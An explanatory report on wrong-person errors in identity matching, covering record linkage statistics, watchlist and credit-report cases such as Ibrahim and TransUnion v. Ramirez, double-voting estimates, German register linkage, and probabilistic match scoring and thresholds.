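# Wrong-person errors: when AI systems follow a record, device or account instead of the person it stands for

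## What it means to have the wrong person

A wrong-person error happens when an organisation, or a computer system working for it, treats one person as another. For example, an airline might turn away a passenger who has the same name as a terrorism suspect, or a hospital might file a blood result under the wrong patient. Such errors are possible because organisations usually deal with people through things that stand for them, such as a record, a name on a list, a phone number, an account, a number plate, or the numerical template that a face-recognition system computes from a photograph. In this report, a *token* is any such stand-in. Acting on a token is safe only as long as it stands for the intended person.

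Statisticians have worked on part of this problem, deciding which records refer to the same person, since the 1940s under the names record linkage and entity resolution. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) defines a unique identifier as an attribute that has the same value in two records exactly when they refer to the same person. This means that no two people share a value and no person has more than one. Names meet neither condition. A unique identifier would make record linkage unnecessary, but many databases don't contain one, sometimes because privacy rules exclude it and sometimes because none exists.

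### From the person meant to the person met

In an invented case, a judge orders the arrest of Daniel Reyes, a roofer who failed to appear in court. A clerk looks him up in the register of drivers and attaches a record to the warrant. The record gives a date of birth, an address and a number plate. Two days later an officer sees the plate and stops the car. The chain runs from the *intended person*, whom the judge meant, through the token, which here is the record, to the person driving.

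The clerk can make a mistake even if the officer makes none. Suppose the judge meant a roofer called Daniel Reyes, but the register has two men of that name and the clerk attaches the record of the other, a schoolteacher. The officer stops the teacher, compares his licence with the warrant, and finds that every detail agrees. Now suppose the clerk picks the right record, but the roofer sold his car last month and the buyer is driving it. This time the officer can see the mistake, because the buyer's licence doesn't match the warrant. A roadside identity check tests whether the driver matches the record, but nothing in the teacher's wallet can show that the clerk chose the wrong record.

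A similar division appears in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's guidance to federal agencies on enrolling people for online services. Resolution establishes that the claimed identity picks out one person in the population served. Validation establishes that the documents and details are genuine and accurate, and verification establishes that they belong to the applicant. A thief with someone else's genuine passport can pass resolution and validation but should fail verification. These steps apply to an applicant who claims an identity, whereas a person picked out by a watchlist has claimed nothing and was absent when somebody wrote the entry.

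American police procedure allows for the possibility that a watchlist match is the wrong person. When an officer's query suggests that a driver may be on the terrorist watchlist, the officer is instructed to contact the FBI's Threat Screening Center, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The center then determines whether the driver is the listed person.

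### Four ways the chain breaks

Two people can share a token, such as a name. Torvik and Smalheiser, whom Binette and Steorts cite, counted 15,980 articles by a "J. Lee" in MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, and found that over two thirds of all authors shared a name with at least one other. A better matching algorithm helps when the records differ in some other field. In a few public voter records from Durham County, North Carolina, that Binette and Steorts reproduce, two men with the same name are easy to separate because one is 26 and the other 55. Two other records give the same woman's name, middle initial, age, race and birthplace, but they have different addresses, and only one lists a party. They could belong to two women or to one who moved, and an algorithm can't determine which by comparing these fields.

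Johndrow, Lum and Dunson (2017) show in *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* that, even in an idealised statistical model, matching records to people accurately is effectively impossible unless the records of different people lie very far apart. They support collecting more data as the remedy. Their simulations suggest that an estimate of how many people a database covers can sometimes be accurate even when records are assigned to the wrong people. That may be good enough for a population estimate, but a passenger at a check-in desk needs to be matched to the right record.

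A token can also pass from one person to another, as when the phone company gives a cancelled number to a new customer or the roofer sells his car. The link to the first person was once correct but is now out of date. NIST's glossary defines an identifier as "never assigned to any other entity within that context". Phone numbers and street addresses don't meet this definition, although organisations match people on them every day. Comparing the numbers more carefully doesn't help here, because they are identical. Knowing the date on which the number went to somebody else does.

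A record can also mix two people's data. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) says watchlist problems can arise when an innocent traveller's identifying details end up in the record of a known or suspected terrorist. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* counts the overwriting of one hospital patient's record with another's data as a safety risk. This is in addition to the problem of duplicates, which make up about 5 to 10 percent of hospital records and result mostly from human error at registration. Better matching can make the effects of a mixed record worse. Because the innocent traveller's details are in the suspect's file, a more accurate matcher will stop her more reliably. Someone has to separate the two people's data, usually by consulting the original documents.

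People also mistype tokens, and some falsify them. Software handles ordinary slips fairly well by counting how many letters would have to change to turn one name into another, but this tolerance can also merge different people. *MediaGraph* (Bali and Kaushik, 2026) describes a program for merging names from Indian newspapers. It had to join "Lalu Prasad" to "Lalu Prasad Yadav", who are one politician, and keep Bhupinder Singh apart from Bhupendra Singh, who are two people. This method can't detect a slip that happens to produce another customer's valid account number, or a stolen passport, which agrees with its own record in every field. The evidence has to come from outside the record, such as from examining the document and the person holding it.

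### The right person, wrongly listed

A *listing error* occurs when a system identifies the right person but attaches a false or unjustified claim to them. GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006) distinguishes this from identifying the wrong person. It uses "misidentification" for a person whom an agency first matches to a name on the watchlist but who, on closer examination, matches no record there. "Mistakenly listed persons" are people who never belonged on the list, or who once did but no longer do.

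An agency can correct a mistaken listing by deleting the entry, but when it misidentifies someone, the entry is about another person and may be correct, so the agency can only note that this traveller is not that suspect. Both groups are among those who complain. Of 289 watchlist-related inquiries that GAO analysed in 2025, 21 came from misidentified people and 88 ended with a removal from the list. GAO counts the mixed record as a listing mistake, which makes sense for an agency that has to edit the list, but it is a wrong-person error in origin because the suspicion was about someone else.

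Rahinah Ibrahim's case tests the distinction. Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, went to San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005 to fly to a conference in Hawaii. Airline staff found her name on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019) how she came to be on the list. In November 2004 an FBI agent had filled in a nomination form that listed six screening databases, with an instruction to tick those she should *not* be added to. He instead ticked the four he wanted her in: the State Department's visa lookout system, the list of passengers for extra screening, and the files that go to Canada and Australia. He left the no-fly list and a border inspection system blank, and so nominated her to only those two.

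*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, decided in 2014 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, involved a listing error. An agent who meant to put Ibrahim on other lists put her on the no-fly list by mistake. The record described Ibrahim and the airline stopped Ibrahim, so a perfect matching algorithm would have stopped her too. The trial judge likened the mistake to "a surgeon amputating the wrong digit", and that surgeon does have the right patient. The case is odd because the agent didn't mean to put anyone on the no-fly list, so the entry had no intended person.

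Ibrahim's case does not fit the classification perfectly. The appeals judges said they did not know how the government first came to flag her. She also belonged to Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association whose name resembles that of Jemaah Islamiyah, a designated terrorist organisation that the agent asked her about in December 2004. The trial judge did not find that the agent had confused the two. If he had, the organisations would in effect have shared an identifier, and the error would have been about the organisation, with Ibrahim herself still correctly identified.

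Ibrahim's troubles continued after the correction. Officials took her off the no-fly list at about the time of the arrest, but the State Department revoked her visa four weeks later, and in March she could not board a flight back to the United States. The government removed her from the central watchlist database in 2006, restored her in March 2007, removed her again that May, and restored her in 2009 under a secret exception to its usual standard. Her lawyers learned about the boxes only in September 2013, more than seven years after she sued, when they questioned the agent, who had not known of the mistake either. It remains unproven that the form caused all of this, though the district court thought her suspicion reasonable. The judge also found that correcting the central database would not automatically have erased copies already sent to other agencies, and ordered the government to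 trace the error through every one of them. A wrong match entered in the database would spread to other agencies in the same way.

### Counting the errors

A *false match* links a person to someone else's record, or links two records that belong to different people. A *missed match* fails to link a person to their own record, or fails to link two records that belong to the same person. Missed matches can also do harm, for example by splitting a patient's history between two incomplete files. Georgia for a time required voter registrations to match driver or Social Security records exactly. Binette and Steorts recount that a typing error, a variant spelling or an outdated record could put a registration on hold.

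A system's false-match rate depends a good deal on which total the false matches are divided by. Suppose, using invented counts, that a system screens 1,000,100 travellers, of whom 100 are on a watchlist.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not matched | 10 | 999,000 | 999,010 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people not on the list whom the system wrongly matches to it, here 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1 percent. The *false discovery rate* is the share of reported matches that are wrong, here 1,000 out of 1,090, or 92 percent. The vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that the system clears 99.9 percent of travellers who are not on the list, even though about nine in ten of the matches that officers see are wrong.

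The gap comes from the *base rate*, which is how common true matches are among the people or pairs compared, here about 1 in 10,000. Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *s* for the share of listed people whom the system finds, here 90 percent. Then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*].

When *b* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce far more false matches than true ones. If the same system is run on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are on the list, it makes about one false match and 90 true ones, a false discovery rate of 1 percent. With the original crowd, the false positive rate would have to fall about elevenfold, to 0.009 percent, for half the matches to be right. The American watchlist showed this pattern in its early years. According to GAO in 2006, about half the possible matches that reached the screening center were misidentifications,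 though misidentified people were probably a small fraction of the hundreds of millions screened.

The base rate of true matches in record linkage is inherently low. Two files that each hold one record for the same 1,000 people yield a million possible pairs, and only 1,000 of them are true matches. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, there would be about as many false links as true matches.

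### Where AI enters

AI can do the matching itself, deciding whether two tokens belong to one person. Face search is a prominent example. Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, reported that the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had found that AI, including Clearview AI's facial recognition, had become a key tool for the FBI. The table's arithmetic applies here because a search for one face among millions of photographs has a very low base rate.

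A scoring model ranks people using records that somebody has already assembled, for instance by risk of fraud, so that an organisation can choose whom to investigate. If it ranks an honest person high based on that person's own data, that is a listing error. But if a record mixes two people's data, the score describes neither of them, however well the model performs on clean records.

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can then act on the result by sending the letter, freezing the account or cancelling the booking. The officer in the invented case sees the driver in person and may notice that the driver is sixty when the warrant describes a man of thirty. An agent usually deals with another token, such as an email address or an account number, and its action can go through before anyone has looked at the person it affects.

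## Choosing identifiers that tell people apart

An organisation without a unique identifier for each person has to combine several details, such as name, date of birth and address, and rely on no two people sharing all of them. Whether this works depends on how common each value is and how many people the organisation compares.

### How coincidences add up

If a file covers 1,000 people with the same first and last name, and their births fall evenly over 60 years, any two of them have a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing a full date of birth, because those years contain 21,900 dates, leaving out leap days. The 1,000 people form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and 499,500 / 21,900 is about 23. A search for records that agree on name and full date of birth would therefore return about 23 pairs of different people, even if the file had no duplicates or typing errors.

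The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Doubling a group of namesakes from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of matching pairs, to about 91 out of 1,999,000, while each person's risk of matching someone else rises from about 4.5 to 9 percent. An identifier that works well in a small clinic can therefore fail in a national register.

The same calculation works for any identifier. If a share *p*ᵢ of the people have the value *i*, then *n* people form on average

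*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × Σ*p*ᵢ²

coincidental pairs. The sum is the chance that two people picked at random agree, and it is smallest when every value is equally common. Popular names raise it, and so do birth dates that bunch together.

Each part of a birth date helps considerably in telling people apart. Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017), in *Pence’s voter fraud commission will almost certainly ‘find’ thousands of duplicate registrations*, started from a commercial file of over 150 million American voters, built so that no two records had the same name and full date of birth. They hid parts of the date and compared the file with itself. With the day hidden, 13.6 percent of voters matched at least one other person. The share rose to 36.2 percent with only the year of birth left, and to 58.6 percent with only the decade.

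The file held 12,553 people registered as Maria Rodriguez, and every one of them born between 1918 and 1999 shared a birth year with at least one other. Because of how they built the file, Pettigrew and Komisarchik could not count namesakes who shared a full date of birth. If the births were spread evenly over 60 years, the arithmetic above gives a rough estimate of 3,600 such pairs.

An extra identifier helps less if it can be partly predicted from those already in use. Sex separates two random people half the time, but it rarely separates two people named Maria Rodriguez. Twins share a birth date and a birthplace, and often a surname and an address. The last four digits of a US Social Security number work much better because they are almost unrelated to a person's name or birthday. Two people share them about once in 10,000 times, which would cut the 23 coincidental pairs to practically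 none.

Both files also have to contain the identifier. *Correcting False Positives* (Rosenzweig and Jonas, 2005) examined airline screening, where the name was often the only field the watchlist and the reservation shared. The company in the next case had more information to work with.

### Matching by name alone

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit reporting companies, began selling lenders and shops a service that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only the customer's first and last names with those on the list, and if they matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report.

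Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California in February 2011 to buy a car with his wife. The salesman ran a credit check and told him that he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name. According to an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion, which TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court, the credit report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and named the two listed men he supposedly matched, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Anyone who compared the birth dates could have seen that he was neither man.

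TransUnion had already lost a similar case. Its software originally treated similar names, such as "Cortez" and "Cortes", as matches, and a customer called Sandra Cortez sued in 2005. In 2010 another federal appeals court upheld the verdict in her favour and pointed out that the company could have checked birth dates. TransUnion responded by requiring an exact match on first and last names, which reduced the false positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

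Even so, nearly every alert was bound to be wrong under either rule, because hardly any car buyers are on the Treasury's list. The Ninth Circuit noted that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert was correct. For tax liens and bankruptcies, the company did require a second identifier, such as an address or date of birth.

The court papers do not establish the total number of people TransUnion flagged. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, but that counts only people who had an alert and asked for their own file between January and July 2011. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then reversed by a 5–4 vote (SCOTUSblog, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*). It held that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court. The 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion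 had sent to other businesses could sue over the matching. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the company's own files.

The decision was about who may sue, and it did not approve matching by name alone. Later that year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2021), which regulates credit reporting, issued an advisory opinion that the practice violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That 1970 law requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The withdrawals did not change the law or the ruling in the Cortez case.

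### Adding a full date of birth

American election officials have tried to find people who vote twice by looking for records with the same name and date of birth. Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt tested this method in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008), using New Jersey's records for the 2004 presidential election. They found 884 pairs of votes cast under the same first name, last name and date of birth. To estimate how many were coincidences, they simulated birthdates, drawing each voter's birth year from the ages of all voters and treating every day of the year as equally likely. After subtracting the coincidences, they estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice.

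The estimate was probably much too high. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) points out that first names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be close in age and share birth dates more often than in the simulation. Birth dates for a given name also cluster within the year. Women called June are often born in June, and many Josefinas are born on 19 March, their name day.

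Goel and colleagues built these patterns into a study of the 2012 presidential election. For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, they counted the pairs of votes with the same birthday, *m*, and subtracted the number to expect by chance:

estimated double votes = [*m* − *q* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2] / (1 − *q*).

Here *n* is the number of votes under that name and birth year, and *q* is the chance that two such people share a birthday. Suppose 200 votes were cast under the name Michael Smith and the birth year 1970, and *q* is 1/365. These votes form 19,900 pairs, of which about 54.5 should share a birthday by chance. If 57 pairs in the file share a birthday, the estimate is 2.5 double votes, but it doesn't identify which of the 57 pairs they are.

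The national file came from a data vendor and held about 126 million votes. Goel and colleagues removed seven states with poor records and everyone listed as born on the first of a month, since officials sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one. This left 104 million votes, with 763,133 matching pairs. They estimated that 21,724 of these pairs were double votes, so about 97 percent of the pairs came from two different people. Scaled up to the whole electorate, their estimate was about one double vote for every 4,000 voters.

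An estimate like this is the small difference between two large numbers. If the expected number of coincidences were 3 percent too low, that error alone would produce more than 20,000 apparent double votes. McDonald and Levitt's method gives about 200,000 on the same data.

Even the lower figure may mostly reflect clerical errors. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. This is a wrong-person error in the voting record, and comparing birth dates would not reveal it. When Goel and colleagues checked poll books in 47 Philadelphia precincts, about 1 percent of the people who hadn't voted according to the poll books were recorded as having voted in the electronic file. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about one in 13,000.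 A rate of 1.3 percent would explain nearly all the apparent double votes.

### Crosscheck and the votes it put at risk

The Interstate Crosscheck Program pooled voter registrations from participating states to find people registered in more than one of them. In 2012 it compared over 45 million records and sent each state a list of those that matched a record in another state on first name, last name and date of birth. Goel and colleagues obtained Iowa's list of 100,140 pairs. Iowa had removed the last four digits of the Social Security numbers for privacy, but indicated whether they matched.

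Only 34,900 pairs had the digits in both records. The digits matched in 25,987 of these, about three quarters, which almost certainly means that each pair was one person with two registrations. They differed in the other 8,913, so each of those pairs was two people unless somebody had made a typing error. Officials could not compare digits for the remaining 65 percent of the list.

Having two registrations is common and usually innocent, because people move and the old state doesn't always remove them. Voting twice is very rare. Among the pairs with known digits in which both registrations had a vote in 2012, the digits agreed in 7 cases and differed in 1,476. So a match on name and birth date correctly indicated double registration about three times in four, but double voting only about once in 200. Pettigrew and Komisarchik conflated double registration with double voting when they wrote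 that at least 199 of every 200 registrations flagged by Crosscheck's method were false matches.

Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when the digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. Indiana's rule required only the name and date of birth to agree. Goel and colleagues calculated the effect of cancelling the older registration in pairs whose digits agreed. In 2,542 of these pairs, the voter had cast a single vote in 2012, using the older registration. Cancelling the older registrations could have blocked more than 300 apparently legitimate votes for each of the 7 double votes prevented.

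Both registrations belonged to the same person in each of these 2,542 cases, so the matches were correct. The mistake was assuming that the person used the newer registration. Some states record when a voter first registered and others when the record last changed, and a person who moves away and later returns may vote under a registration that still shows the original date. Indiana's rule would also have caused wrong-person errors, by cancelling the registrations of people who only shared identifying details with someone in another state.

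The records with known digits may not be typical. But even if double votes were ten times as common as in Iowa's list, the policy would risk about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

### What more identifiers can do

Germany plans to replace its census survey with government registers in 2031. Its statistical office will search for people listed in the residents' register in up to ten other registers, such as those for tax or driving licences, to see whether they have had recent contact with the authorities. If the office misses a match, someone who still lives in Germany could appear to have left.

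Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, simulated this linkage on an invented population of 80,206,770 people with realistic households, names and birthplaces. They created registers from this population and introduced typing errors, old addresses and missing parts of names. They tested 1,458 combinations, varying how bad the errors were, how much of the population a register covered, how current it was, whether it contained duplicates, which identifiers it held and how many records carried a unique number. They used the same linkage software as the statistical office, set to avoid false matches even if that meant missing true ones.

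The table gives the average share of true matches that the software missed when no record had a unique number and no register had duplicates. The error levels are set at 4, 8 and 16 times the rates from a study of school records in Hamburg, because mistakes build up over time.

| Identifiers compared | Low errors | Medium errors | High errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Name, date of birth, sex | 3.8% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
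| The same plus place of birth | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| The same plus birth name, country of birth and location of home | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

Adding place of birth made a large difference, but the three fields added after it helped little. More accurate records also helped. The software missed fewer matches with place of birth and a low error rate than with every identifier and a medium error rate.

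Even a small percentage is a lot of people in a country this size. Schnell and Weiand expect 500,000 to 1,000,000 missed matches for each register that covers at least half the population, even if the records are current, have few errors and no duplicates, and include all the identifiers. Some people are too similar to others on every field to be told apart, and there is a good chance that a large register includes somebody similar.

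Duplicates led to more false matches, mainly because of how the software resolves doubtful cases. If each person appears only once in each register, linking a record to its partner rules out every other candidate for that partner. If a register may contain a person twice, the software can't rule out the other candidates, and it may link a second record that belongs to somebody else. In the least favourable conditions that Schnell and Weiand report (1 percent duplicates, no updating and no unique numbers), each register had between about 12,000 and 61,000 false matches. There were far more missed matches, as expected, because the software was set to avoid false matches.

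### Why some people have more doubles

Wrong-person errors more often affect people whose names are common in their community. If two communities are the same size, but one has 1,000 equally common surnames and the other has 100, two random members of the second are ten times as likely to share a surname. CFPB's *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching* warned that name-only matching probably produces more mismatches for Hispanic people and other groups. The CFPB was judging likely risk, not counting errors, but the arithmetic supports its warning wherever many people share a few surnames.

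Names from another script cause a different problem. An Arabic name has no single correct spelling in Latin letters, so the watchlist software that Rosenzweig and Jonas describe treated "Mohamed" and "Mohammed" as the same name. This helps it catch a listed man whose airline used the other spelling, but it also compares every traveller called Mohammed with every Mohamed on the list. That adds a risk of false matches that people whose names have one usual spelling don't face. Requiring an exact spelling match would prevent some of these false matches, but in a voter or hospital register it would also separate more people with such names from their own records.

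Software that expects one first name and one last name can also discard the part that tells people apart. Both men on the Treasury's list had a second surname, Aguirre or Rivera, as is usual in Spanish-speaking countries. TransUnion's check matched them to a man named simply Sergio Ramirez. In the Hamburg school records, mismatched names most often differed in the number of parts, typically because the residents' register had a full name such as "Thomas Peter" and the school had only "Thomas". Schnell and Weiand shortened every name to its first part, which made true matches easier to find but also makes "Thomas Peter" and "Thomas Michael" identical.

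The Hamburg study also found different error rates for people born in Germany and people born abroad, and the simulation kept these rates separate. An average for a whole register can therefore hide a much worse rate for one group. A match on date of birth is also weak evidence for somebody with a placeholder date, such as the first of a month. In the American voter file, 14 percent of the votes belonged to people listed as born on the first of a month, when about 3 percent would be normal.

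### A number for everyone

A universal identifying number, given to each person once and recorded in every register, would solve many of these problems. It would distinguish Maria Rodriguez from others with her name, and it would stay the same when she married or when her name was written in another script. People who share their names with many others would therefore benefit most.

Germany has chosen this route with a 2021 law that extends the existing tax number to about 50 registers as an interim solution, with a separate number to follow. Schnell and Weiand's statistical model implies that missed matches fall by 53 to 59 percent, depending on the other identifiers, if 70 percent of records carry the number, and by 77 to 83 percent if 90 percent do. The reduction is smaller than the share of records with a number because, in the simulation, the records without one tend to have the most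 errors.

The simulation assumed that every number was correct, which is optimistic. Numbers first have to be matched to old records, and the only way to do this automatically is to compare names, birth dates and other ordinary identifiers with the tax register. Schnell and Weiand describe this as moving the problem to another linkage. Between 2007 and 2014, while Germany was introducing the tax number, officials could not uniquely assign an average of 23.5 percent of the entries, and they later deleted about 106,000 duplicates. Schnell and Weiand expect it to take decades before most registers hold numbers recorded at registration instead of added afterwards.

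A wrong number may be harder to notice than a wrong name. If a clerk gives one woman's number to her namesake, the numbers in their records will match, and an office that checks only the number has no reason to look further. The same happens if two people use one number, whether by mistake or by fraud. Comparing names and birth dates as well would catch some of these cases, but not those where namesakes share a birth date. Crosscheck's guidance included a similar check, asking for consistent middle names even where the Social Security digits agreed.

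The main objection to using the same number across records is privacy. If a number appears in tax, medical and police files, anyone who holds two of those files can combine them, including people with no right to. Governments therefore restrict such numbers, which makes them less useful for matching. American states leave Social Security numbers out of their public voter files. When a presidential commission asked the states for voter data in 2017, 22 refused and another 17 offered only what was already public, according to Pettigrew and Komisarchik. As a compromise, Iowa told Goel and colleagues whether two numbers agreed without disclosing either. This works only if a trusted office holds both numbers and compares them.

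Some people will have no number in the file. In the first trial of adding the tax number to Germany's weapons register, officials could assign one to only about 90 percent of the people in it. Germany also has an estimated 180,000 to 520,000 unregistered migrants, who don't appear in any of the registers planned for the census. An agency that accepts only the number will turn such people away or lose track of them. If it falls back on names and birth dates, it will be using ordinary matching for people whose records are often the hardest to match.

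## Scoring a possible match and setting the threshold

An organisation that matches people by name and date of birth has to decide how much agreement is enough. If it requires every field to agree, a single typing error makes it miss a true match, and agreement on "Smith" counts for as much as agreement on a rare surname. Fixed rules like this are still the most common method, according to Binette and Steorts, but probability-based scoring has generally done better in studies comparing the two. A scoring program gives each pair of records a *match score* for how well they agree, and treats the two records as belonging to one person if the score is above a *threshold*.

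The method comes from a Canadian study of hereditary disease. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 births in British Columbia to 114,471 marriages to follow families over time. Fellegi and Sunter, two government statisticians, turned the approach into a general theory in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), and most probabilistic linkage since then has built on their model.

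### Cleaning the records and choosing pairs

A program first puts all the records into the same form. It splits names and addresses into separate fields, standardises spellings and may convert nicknames to formal names. It should also delete values that somebody typed only to fill a box. *A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* (Kannangara, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which holds data on about 17 million customers. The system removes dummy phone numbers, such as a row of zeros, because two strangers with the same dummy number would otherwise appear to share a phone.

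Comparing every record with every other soon becomes impractical as files grow. The bank's system has handled files of up to 15.7 million records, which would form about 123 trillion pairs. Programs therefore use *blocking*, comparing only records that already agree on something, such as postcode and year of birth.

Newcombe and colleagues blocked on the sound of surnames, using a phonetic code called Soundex. It keeps the first letter of a name and turns the rest into three digits, so many variant spellings get the same code. The computer compared a birth with a marriage only if the codes agreed for both the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name. Nearly 80 percent of the code pairs in the marriage file occurred only once, so the computer rarely had to compare a birth with more than one or two marriages. However, it never compared the records in about 1.6 percent of true links, because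 a spelling difference had changed one of the codes.

No threshold can recover a match that blocking has left out. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* (Asher, Resnick and colleagues, 2020) recommends several blocking passes for large projects. One pass might compare records with the same postcode and birth year, and another those with the same first and last names. An error in the postcode then hides a match only from the first pass. The Australian bank's system blocks on every combination of the chosen fields but skips any block with more than 1,000 records. This saves a lot of computing but makes missed matches more likely for people with common names. If two records for one John Smith agree only on the name, the program will probably never compare them, though it would compare two such records for someone with a rare name.

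### Turning agreement into a score

The program next compares each remaining pair field by field. It may record simply that a field agrees or disagrees, or it may use finer levels, such as "identical", "one character different" and "different". The Fellegi-Sunter model then needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person.
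- *u* is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people.

Typing errors, name changes and house moves lower *m*. Common values raise *u*, which is about 0.5 for sex and very small for a full date of birth.

When a field agrees, it adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score. When it disagrees, it adds log₂[(1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)], which is normally negative. A missing value adds nothing. The logarithms are base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. The values below are illustrative.

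| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Given name | 0.90 | 0.005 | 180 | +7.5 | −3.3 |
| Year of birth | 0.97 | 0.015 | 65 | +6.0 | −5.0 |
| Day and month of birth | 0.96 | 0.0027 | 356 | +8.5 | −4.6 |

Two records that agree on all four fields score 31.9. If only the given names differ, the score is 21.1, so one typing error doesn't rule out a match.

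These *u* values are averages, and a program can do better by using the frequency of the particular name. Newcombe and colleagues calculated that agreement on a value is worth roughly −log₂ of its frequency. According to Asher and colleagues, about 1 American in 800 is called Jane and 1 in 6,500 is called Jana, so agreement on "Jane" is worth 9.6 points and agreement on "Jana" 12.7. This adjustment matters most to people with common names, because an average weight would exaggerate the evidence that they are the same person as someone who shares their name.

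### Why full agreement can still be weak evidence

A score measures only the evidence from the comparison. To get the probability of a true match, one also needs the *prior odds*, which are the odds that the two records belong to the same person before anyone compares them:

odds of a true match = prior odds × (*m*₁/*u*₁) × (*m*₂/*u*₂) × …

In the illustrative table, the four ratios multiply to about 3.9 billion. Suppose an airline checks its passengers against a watchlist of 100,000 records, each for a different person, and one passenger in a million is on the list. The prior odds that a given passenger and a given record belong to the same person are 1 in 100 billion. Multiplying by 3.9 billion gives odds of about 0.039 to 1. So a passenger whose surname, given name and full date of birth all agree with a record has only about a 4 percent chance of being the listed person.

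Counting passengers gives the same answer. A million passengers and 100,000 records form 100 billion pairs, and all but one of them match a passenger with someone else's record. Different people agree on all four fields about once in 4.9 billion pairs, so about 20 innocent passengers will match by coincidence. The one listed passenger has about an 80 percent chance of matching on every field, because the record may contain an error. On average, there will be about 21 matches, of which 0.8 will be true.

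One more field can change the result completely, depending on how rarely strangers share its value. The next table starts from the 4 percent and adds a fifth field, again with illustrative numbers.

| Fifth field | *m* | *u* | Chance of a true match if it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 7% | 0.08% |
| Place of birth | 0.90 | 0.01 | 78% | 0.4% |
| Last four digits of Social Security number | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.08% |

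Agreement on sex adds very little, but disagreement is strong evidence that the records belong to two people, because sex is seldom recorded incorrectly. Newcombe and colleagues measured the effect of adding a field, the couple's ages, in real data. In a sample of 2,174 true links, false links amounted to 1.2 percent without the ages and 0.23 percent with them.

The same agreement makes a true match much more likely in a hospital. Suppose a hospital holds records for 200,000 patients, and 90 percent of the people who arrive already have one. The prior odds for a given pair are then about 1 in 222,000, and a pair that agrees on the four original fields is a true match more than 99.9 percent of the time. A threshold that works well at a reception desk could therefore be far too low for a watchlist. The share of false links also depends on file size. Newcombe and colleagues found false links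 in 0.7 percent of their results, and warned that the share would grow in proportion to the number of marriages searched, so a file ten times as large would have given about 7 percent.

Some records hold too little information to match anybody reliably. If the watchlist entry in the example had only a surname and a given name, a passenger who agreed on both would be the listed person about one time in 585,000. Splink, free linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, can find such records by comparing each one with itself. A record that scores below the threshold even when matched with itself is "unlinkable". In the demonstration file used in Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model*, about 1.3 percent of records were unlinkable at a threshold of roughly 98.6 percent probability.

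### Setting the thresholds

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person for review. An organisation first chooses the share of different-person pairs it will tolerate linking and the share of same-person pairs it will tolerate rejecting. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for those two error rates, ranking pairs by *m*/*u* and cutting the ranking at two points leaves the fewest pairs to review.

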